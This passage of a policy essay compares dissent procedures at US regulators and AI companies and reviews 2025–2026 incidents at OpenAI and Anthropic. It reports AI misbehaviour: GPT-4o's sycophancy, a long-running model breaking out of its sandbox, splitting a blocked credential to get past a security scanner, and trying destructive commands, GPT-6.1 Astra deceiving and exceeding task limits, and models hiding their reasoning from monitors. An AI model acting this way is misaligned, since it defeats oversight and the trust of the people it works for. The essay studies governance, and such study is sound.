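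The reviewers had objected mainly to the weak evidence of benefit, so the deaths do not show that they were right about everything. The FDA could not have known in 2024 that these two boys would die. But when the evidence of benefit is weak, there is little to weigh against a serious harm. The FDA withdrew the part of the approval with the least evidence behind it and kept the part for which Marks had at least some trial data. His published memo helps outsiders see that difference, although it did not make the wider approval safer.

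Sarepta is testing whether giving the immune-suppressing drug sirolimus before Elevidys could make the therapy safe enough to offer again to patients who cannot walk (Sarepta, 2026). In July, Fidler (2026) reported in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* that sales of the therapy were declining and competitors were emerging.

### Stricter than the staff: the COVID-19 vaccines

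Marks left the FDA in spring 2025, and Vinay Prasad took over the biologics center in May. Prasad had long criticized the agency for approving products on thin evidence, and he soon overruled staff in the opposite direction from Woodcock and Marks.

That month the FDA approved two COVID-19 vaccines, Novavax's Nuvaxovid and Moderna's mNEXSPIKE. Staff had concluded that the benefits of both outweighed the risks for everyone aged 12 and over. Prasad limited the approvals to people aged 65 and over and people aged 12 to 64 with a condition that put them at higher risk of severe illness. The FDA published his memos in July.

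Prasad argued that healthy young people had less to gain from the vaccines than early in the pandemic, because most people now had some immunity from vaccination or infection and severe illness had become less common. In his view, even rare side effects, including undiscovered ones, might outweigh the benefit. He wanted new randomized trials in healthy people before the FDA recommended the vaccines for them more widely. The staff relied on trials that had included people aged 12 and older and on the safety record of similar vaccines.

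Prasad was right that the expected benefit had shrunk for healthy young people, and Novavax's main trials dated from early in the pandemic. His argument about undiscovered harms is much less convincing. Any vaccine might have some, so a regulator who gives them weight needs to explain how likely and how serious they would have to be to justify a restriction. Otherwise the same argument could support restricting almost anything.

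Because Prasad put his reasons in writing, other scientists can separate the stronger argument from the weaker one and test both against later data on illness and side effects. Publishing the memos does not make the weaker argument more sound. In August 2025 the FDA placed similar limits on other COVID-19 vaccines.

The harm from a mistake is also easier to trace in some of these cases than in others. If Marks was wrong, patients received a risky treatment that did not help them, and doctors could report the deaths. If Prasad was wrong, some people who would otherwise have been vaccinated became ill, but nobody can identify them individually. Woodcock complained in 2016 that regulators neglect this second kind of error. People who design dissent procedures may neglect it too if they assume that objectors always urge caution.

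### Moderna's influenza vaccine

In February 2026 the FDA refused to review Moderna's application for an mRNA influenza vaccine, in a letter that Prasad signed. Moderna had tested the vaccine in about 40,000 adults aged 50 and over, comparing it with a standard-dose influenza vaccine. Prasad objected that the trial had not compared the new vaccine with the best available care, because American health authorities recommend stronger vaccines for people aged 65 and over.

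Moderna replied that the FDA had accepted the comparison before the trial began, although the agency had advised using a stronger vaccine for older participants. According to press reports, career staff had been ready to review the application, and David Kaslow, who headed the vaccines office, had written a memo explaining why the FDA should review it.

Prasad's point about people over 65 was scientifically sound, because a vaccine that beats a standard dose might still be worse than what older Americans already receive. But this was a reason to examine the application critically or to limit any approval by age, and it hardly applied to people between 50 and 64. By refusing to review the application, the FDA also prevented its own staff from assessing the rest of the evidence.

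Unlike the earlier overrides, this one became public through Moderna, which released the refusal letter, and through people who described the internal disagreement to reporters. The reviews were not published because there was no approval to trigger their publication.

The refusal lasted about two weeks. Moderna met with the agency and proposed standard approval for people aged 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for those 65 and over, with a further study in older adults. The FDA agreed to review the application on that basis and set August 5, 2026, as its target date for a decision.

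The staff's objection had not been enough to get the application reviewed. Moderna succeeded because it had a right to a meeting, a strong financial reason to request one and a compromise to offer. Companies can fight overly strict decisions this way, but patients who may be harmed when a director approves too much have no comparable way to object. The objecting reviewers may be the only people inside the agency arguing for them.

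## What AI companies' rules say about objections to a release

After the FDA approves a new drug, it must publish a summary of how its reviewers disagreed, but no American law requires an AI company to do the same after releasing a model. How a company handles an employee's objection depends mostly on its own frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish one, and all three make release decisions internally.

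### Anthropic's two routes

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic's specialists write the draft, and the company asks other employees to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the employees' comments. These two officials decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what it means for releasing or developing models.

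After approving the report, they must send it, their decision and the internal comments to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the board. An NRC non-concurrence is also sent with a document to the commissioners, but they receive it before they vote. Anthropic's directors normally see the comments only after the chief executive has decided.

The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as extra oversight for special cases. A second check seems useful here because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others.

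Employees can also report a possible breach of the policy, and the company owes them more if they do.

| | Comments on a Risk Report | Report of a possible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Weak methods, gaps, missing evidence | Failure to follow the policy |
| Who can use it | Employees whom the company asks | Any employee, anonymously if they wish |
| What the company must do | Pass the comments to the decision-makers, then to the board and the trust | Investigate promptly, correct a substantiated breach, record the findings |
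| What the board receives | The comments, after approval | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of a substantiated breach that poses a material safety risk |
| Explicit protection from retaliation in the policy | No | Yes |

An engineer who thinks a safety test was too short would have to use the first route. The Risk Report must explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks, but nobody has to answer an individual comment, tell its author what happened to it, or publish it. Anthropic's voluntary commitments also include a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In February 2026 the company added a way to ask informally about possible breaches, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

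The policy also ties these comments to the Risk Reports, which Anthropic doesn't issue for every new model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve the release. But the policy doesn't require the company to collect internal comments on that analysis or send them to the board.

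Until July, all employees with ordinary clearance could read the full Risk Report. Anthropic now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because some of the evidence is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. The precaution is reasonable, but it means fewer people can check the whole argument.

Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so the rules an employee learned in winter might have changed by summer. The board approves each change after consulting the trust, and the company publishes a log of the changes.

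### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them. The group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the process. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of these rules, also states that leadership makes the final decisions. The company documents the group's reasoning, but the framework has no procedure for a member who disagrees to publish a separate opinion.

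The framework did not name the group's members when OpenAI published it, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. If the group split over a model, outsiders would not know the margin or which specialists were on each side.

A dispute in February 2026 showed that an outsider can learn little from a group's conclusion. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its framework ambiguous and said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods.

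OpenAI cited indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, as evidence that the model could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Experts could easily disagree about this, but the company presented the group's view as a single judgment.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, most of the text dated from December 2023 and no longer suited the models the company was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model, Astra, that seemed close to the framework's highest risk level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI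 safety standoff* reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. So the existing framework could delay a release, at least when the leadership shared the concern.

The replacement does not seem to have appeared yet, so the 2025 decision rules probably still apply. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the model the highest rating under the existing framework. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for "safety cases", structured arguments that an activity is acceptably safe, and mentioned that a framework to codify them was still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November overview, covers containment, monitoring and incident handling.

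Safety cases could make it easier to object. OpenAI wants written safety documentation before it continues any major training run that rewards a model for good results, so reviewers would have a specific argument to dispute well before a release. They would still need someone who is required to answer their objections. It is also unclear who the reviewers would be. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

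Google DeepMind's framework also relies on safety cases. The company reviews one before it releases a model that has reached a dangerous level of capability. The framework's third version extended these reviews to some large-scale uses inside the company (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). An internal governance body has to find the safety case adequate. Google DeepMind has published less than Anthropic or OpenAI about who makes that judgment, so an outsider can't tell how far up a reviewer's objection would go.

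### Disagreements that became public

AI companies rarely publish an employee's criticism of a model. Anthropic did so in 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work. It showed the full text to its Stress-Testing Team and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and asked both to comment on the passages it planned to withhold. It made some changes in response and published the team's review along with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

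METR's review of the next report, from February 2026, contains unusual detail about disagreement among Anthropic's staff. The company had argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had mastered most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50 percent.

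Five of the 16 participants initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic's risk report then stated that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

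METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It objected that the company had followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question too, and a follow-up with all 16 could have found errors in both directions. If Anthropic had agreed with each of the five on a summary of their view, as the NRC tries to do with objectors, it would probably have noticed the missing answer.

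METR also disputed the report's reasoning. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could do all of a researcher's job, but METR replied that progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR (2026) wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence about the model, but nobody could have had it when Anthropic decided to release Opus 4.6. A review this late can't inform the release it examines, though it can improve the next report.

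METR published one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections. Readers who compare the two can see that Anthropic accepted the criticism about the missing answer, but that METR's objections to the survey's design and the broader argument remained.

### Better access, less visible evidence

Anthropic had the power to veto METR's review of the February report and a review of the August 2026 Risk Report's section on misalignment, the risk that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. It did not block or redact either review, according to METR and to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

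In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

The first results came out on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low on July 15, the date the August report covers. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

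Readers can't fully assess that disagreement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and list some of the evidence it couldn't discuss. The NRC similarly released the objection about the BWRX-300 reactor with much of the technical argument removed.

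Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence may be sound, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic was the company under review, and it chose what to remove. Someone independent of Anthropic and METR could have read the redacted passages and reported whether they supported METR's conclusion.

Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only if the company itself concludes that a model has crossed its main threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report. METR's access goes well beyond what the policy required, so the policy would not prevent Anthropic from withdrawing much of it.

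Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. According to thezvi, the review raised the problem that developers who know how they will test a model may shape it to pass. Publishing this criticism is useful, but Claude's review is a poor substitute for one signed by an employee, because Anthropic trained Claude and the assessment is about whether such models can be trusted.

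METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered the AI agents these companies use internally and did not review a particular release decision. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a minority opinion from its own staff about whether to release a model.

### California's protection for people who report danger

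California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. A company that promised in its framework to answer every internal objection in writing might therefore be legally required to do so. But the law lets each company decide what to promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it.

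The fullest promises may also fall outside what the law enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its safety work, including practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic's policy likewise refers to separate documents for complying with laws such as SB 53. It is therefore unclear whether California could penalize Anthropic for failing to send employees' comments to its board.

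SB 53 protects employees more directly through its whistleblower rules, which cover people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a colleague with the authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

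Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. The company must give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not share a report with any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. In these respects the law gives employees more than the NRC's procedure does, which does not accept anonymous submissions and normally ends with the Executive Director.

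The rules suit reports of violations much better than objections that the evidence is weak. Michael Peck argued that Diablo Canyon was operating outside its licence, and an AI employee with a similar complaint could report a broken rule. Tristan Massie argued that Biogen had not shown that aducanumab worked. An AI evaluator in a similar position might think a company's tests are too weak to support its claim that a model is safe, without knowing whether the model is dangerous. The more carefully the evaluator describes this uncertainty, the harder it is to allege a specific and substantial danger.

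A whistleblower channel is an awkward way to handle a technical disagreement, even one that qualifies. The investigator has to find out whether someone broke a rule or concealed a danger, and can close the case without deciding whose reading of the evidence was better. Colleagues may also take the report as an accusation, which gives an employee who only wants a second opinion on a test good reason not to file one.

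A procedure for technical disagreement could not replace whistleblower protection, because it sends the objection to the managers responsible for the decision, who may be hiding the problem. It also can't give an employee the right to go to the authorities.

### Europe, New York and the White House accord

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing ordinary disagreement. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have. Under its safety chapter, signatories should promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples include letting staff challenge decisions about serious risks, giving risk assessors enough independence, and using anonymous surveys to check whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns.

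Such surveys could supply the kind of evidence about reprisal that the NRC lacked for years. But the code lists these practices as examples of a healthy culture and does not set out a procedure, so a company could encourage debate in meetings without recording who opposed a release or why. The code's example on retaliation is also narrower than its example on challenging decisions, since it concerns people who give the authorities information about serious risks.

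New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, will also require large developers to publish safety rules and report serious incidents. It has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects people who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An evaluator who simply found the evidence for a release unconvincing would have the same difficulty as in California.

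Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's October announcement.

An auditor with access to a company's files could check whether reviewers' objections reached the person who approved a release and whether that person answered them. Anthropic's policy already provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were right. The accord's effect on dissent will depend on whether companies keep reviewers' objections on file and let an auditor read them.

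## Objections inside AI companies, 2025 and 2026

No AI company appears to have published a complete record of its employees' objections to a release. Outsiders learn about these disputes from company statements, reporters and former employees. All of the incidents below involve OpenAI, and only the last also involves Anthropic. OpenAI has described some of its own mistakes in public and reporters follow it closely, so this selection doesn't show that it treats objectors worse than its competitors do.

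### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how the company reviewed the update. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared a small number of users' reactions to the new version with reactions to the old one. Experienced staff also talked to the model in sessions called "vibe checks", which the company relied on to catch problems that the other tests might miss.

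OpenAI's update generally did well in automated tests, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the launch tests measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call". It has not said who made the decision or whether the testers put their doubts in writing.

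By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first public explanation, reproduced in part in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on May 2 added the testers' doubts and more detail about the training. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

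The A/B test had the same weakness because it also measured what users liked, so it was likely to miss this fault. OpenAI still gave the test more weight than its experts' judgment. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

But the testers had given the decision-maker very little information. An NRC engineer who files a differing professional opinion has to explain what could happen if the agency rejects it. The testers probably could not have explained this, so a form that required it might have screened out a concern that turned out to be correct. A manager could instead have asked them to keep using the model until they could describe what bothered them.

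It would also help to know how often testers had doubts about updates that caused no trouble. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had doubts about most of them, the decision to launch this one would be easier to understand.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even without precise measurements and even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight. Both commitments are useful, but OpenAI did not explain who would judge a tester's doubts or whether the tester would receive an answer.

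### The plan for an adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for "verified adults", The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI had banned sexually explicit content since late 2021. Altman argued that the company should treat adults like adults and was not "the elected moral police of the world", according to da Costa's *OpenAI’s X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*.

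Altman's argument works only if OpenAI can tell adults from children. The company's age-prediction system at first mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so da Costa estimated that 12 million of them might gain access. That figure assumes OpenAI launched without improving the system, but even a much lower error rate would give many children access.

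In January 2026 OpenAI's advisory council on well-being and AI, whose members have backgrounds in psychology, unanimously opposed the planned adult mode, da Costa reported. The members worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors would get past the age checks. One member cited users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. Those deaths are a serious reason for caution, but they happened without an adult mode and do not show how much sexual content would add to the danger.

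Outsiders know much less about the council's advice than about an FDA advisory committee's public vote. Da Costa does not quote any council documents or name any members, so a reader cannot tell whether the members opposed an adult mode altogether or only one with unreliable age checks.

Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, had also opposed the plan. She had warned colleagues that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were insufficient, according to da Costa. OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Currency republished. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and denied that her departure was related to issues she had raised, TechSpot reported.

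Da Costa suggested that the timing looked like "strategic housecleaning". The timing is a reason to investigate, but it is consistent with either a genuine complaint or a pretext for removing a critic. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know when the colleague complained, when Beiermeister first objected to the plan, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other executives. The company has good reasons to keep most of that private. The NRC faces the same difficulty because its rules let managers take unrelated personnel action against someone who has filed an objection.

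OpenAI postponed the adult mode in February 2026 but did not cancel it at that point. The council's opposition may have contributed to the delay. The faulty age checks may also have contributed, and they would have been a problem even if the council had supported the plan.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI has also held models back. In 2026 it let some employees use a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry. The model behaved in ways the company's tests had not predicted, so OpenAI suspended access. It disclosed this on July 20 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), several weeks after restoring limited access.

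In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the instructions for its benchmark said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems, and then posted its work. In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running.

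OpenAI did not say who requested or ordered the suspension. Staff may all have agreed on it once they saw what the model had done. The decision to restore access was more open to disagreement.

Before doing so, the company trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session. OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

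One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect. In another, the model tried without good reason to connect to other employees' computing resources, and failed. A reviewer could reasonably have objected to rating these actions low in severity, because they failed without the model choosing to hold back. NRC staff disagreed over a similar question when the agency proposed to treat most lapses without an actual effect as minor. OpenAI's account does not indicate whether anyone on its staff challenged the ratings.

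Axios reported that when OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August over its possible hacking abilities, Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety work. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI would have lost more researchers without a pause. Several senior people had already left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems.

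The threat of resignations can influence a company, but it is a poor substitute for recorded dissent. Axios did not report why Heidecke and the others left, so nobody can count their departures as objections to Astra. Even an employee who resigns in protest may not give the company a technical argument to answer.

The slowdown was brief. OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which people expected to be much better at working without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

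Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed the limits of a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision to scrap the model but argued that a private company should not be the one making it.

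The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about how the company treats objectors, because the test results supported anyone who opposed GPT-6.1 Astra. The testers who doubted the GPT-4o update did so despite favorable results. OpenAI's 2025 promise would be harder to keep if staff distrusted a model that had passed every test. The August slowdown was closer to that situation, since the company acted without proof that Astra was too dangerous.

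Some employees may also have objected in the other direction, because they thought that the alignment tests exaggerated the danger of GPT-6.1 Astra or that OpenAI could safely release it to a few customers. A record of dissent would be incomplete without those views, just as the FDA's record on aducanumab would be incomplete without the views of the reviewers who wanted standard approval.

### The dismissals of October 2026

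On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator brought in after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Balesni had also worked on the investigation that followed. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

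OpenAI told reporters that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. It later described a pattern of misconduct but gave no details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On October 9 the company cited a "thorough investigation" and violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

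Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published their own account the day before in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table combines the letter with their statements on social media.

| Employee | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the employee | The employee's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this in person, not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they then stood |
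| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| Balesni | No specific reason reported | He removed sensitive details before sharing material outside the company and kept his managers informed |

The evidence does not support the claim that OpenAI fired three people for talking to METR, an outside evaluator. Contact with METR is the stated reason in only one of the three cases, and Korbak is the only source for it. Forlini reported that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation. Wang said her case began with an email inbox.

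The main dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Both could be partly right, since a general rule against sharing confidential documents may have been clear while staff still had to guess what they could show METR. An investigator needs to share a lot to earn an outside evaluator's trust, but a company has good reason to control information about its security weaknesses.

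In the letter, the three also responded to two suspicions that OpenAI has not publicly confirmed as reasons for the decision. They denied leaking information for a September article about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They said they had heard rumours about a memo at board level, but nobody at the company had raised it with them. If the memo played a part in the decision, they had no chance to answer the accusation.

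This case differs from the NRC and FDA overrides because the letter does not describe a particular release that the three opposed and management approved. Its clearest technical objection concerns monitorability, meaning how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works. Korbak had investigated why monitorability had dropped in models of Astra's class, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it. They argued that developers should not make changes that reduce it further while still depending on it for safety.

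Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Outsiders cannot confirm that motive, but the firings could have a chilling effect regardless, because colleagues who do not know what the three did wrong may avoid doing anything similar. Wang warned remaining colleagues that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

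Some evidence suggests that staff could still voice concern about AI in general. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the petition in July for government support in pacing AI development. But a person who signs with hundreds of colleagues risks much less than one who discusses an internal failure with an outside evaluator.

OpenAI could reduce that fear even if all three dismissals were justified. The letter's signers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which it could do without revealing anything about the three people dismissed. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as grounds for limiting METR's work, and asked it to keep Altman's September 12 promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

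### Doubts about the strongest models

On November 24, 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their employers' strongest unreleased models could be made safe enough to release. Her sources were more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

These sources said that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Several employees thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

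The sources also reported that some advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. If the sources are right, the warning about monitorability from Korbak and his colleagues deserves more attention, whatever the reason for their dismissal.

Mills had a large number of sources, so she probably was not describing the complaints of only one or two unhappy people. Their number still does not show how common the doubts are, because the two companies employ thousands of people, some of her sources worked outside them, and worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter. The sources may have stayed anonymous because they feared reprisal, but employees usually need permission to discuss unreleased products with the press, whatever their opinion.

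Anthropic's alignment lead had already written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The statement was in line with an essay by the company's chief executive, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a senior employee who contradicted him.

Neither company denied in its published reply that these debates were happening. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

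Anthropic also replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI's long-running model, for example, escaped its sandbox while only employees were using it. An employee who objects only when the company proposes a public release may be months too late. But the reply does not address the argument that the companies should stop training stronger models, and neither company has published a response to that argument.

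### What a dissent file would show

Outsiders know some facts about each of these disputes, but they cannot read an objector's technical argument alongside the decision-maker's answer. They can do so for the AP1000 shield building, where John Ma objected and Thomas Bergman answered. OpenAI gives reasons for its decisions in its accounts but rarely names the people on each side. Press reports on the adult mode name an objector but include little of her argument.

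| Incident | What a file of the objections could show |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | What the testers wrote, how many had doubts, and whether any of them advised against the launch |
| Adult mode | The questions OpenAI put to its council, the council's advice, the date and content of Beiermeister's objections, and the company's replies |
| Long-running model | Who wanted to suspend access, and whether anyone opposed restoring it |
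| Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra | What the Safety Advisory Group recommended, and whether any member disagreed |
| October dismissals | Whether the three had raised technical objections, and how managers answered them |
| Doubts in November | How many employees had objected in writing, to which models, and on what evidence |

A company could not publish all of this. The Astra file might help hackers, and a council member who describes a user's suicide may have to protect the family's privacy. Most of the evidence about why OpenAI fired Beiermeister or the three researchers belongs in confidential personnel records, not in a file of technical objections. But that file could still show whether they had objected before the company began investigating them.

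## Comparing the cases and designing a dissent procedure for an AI release

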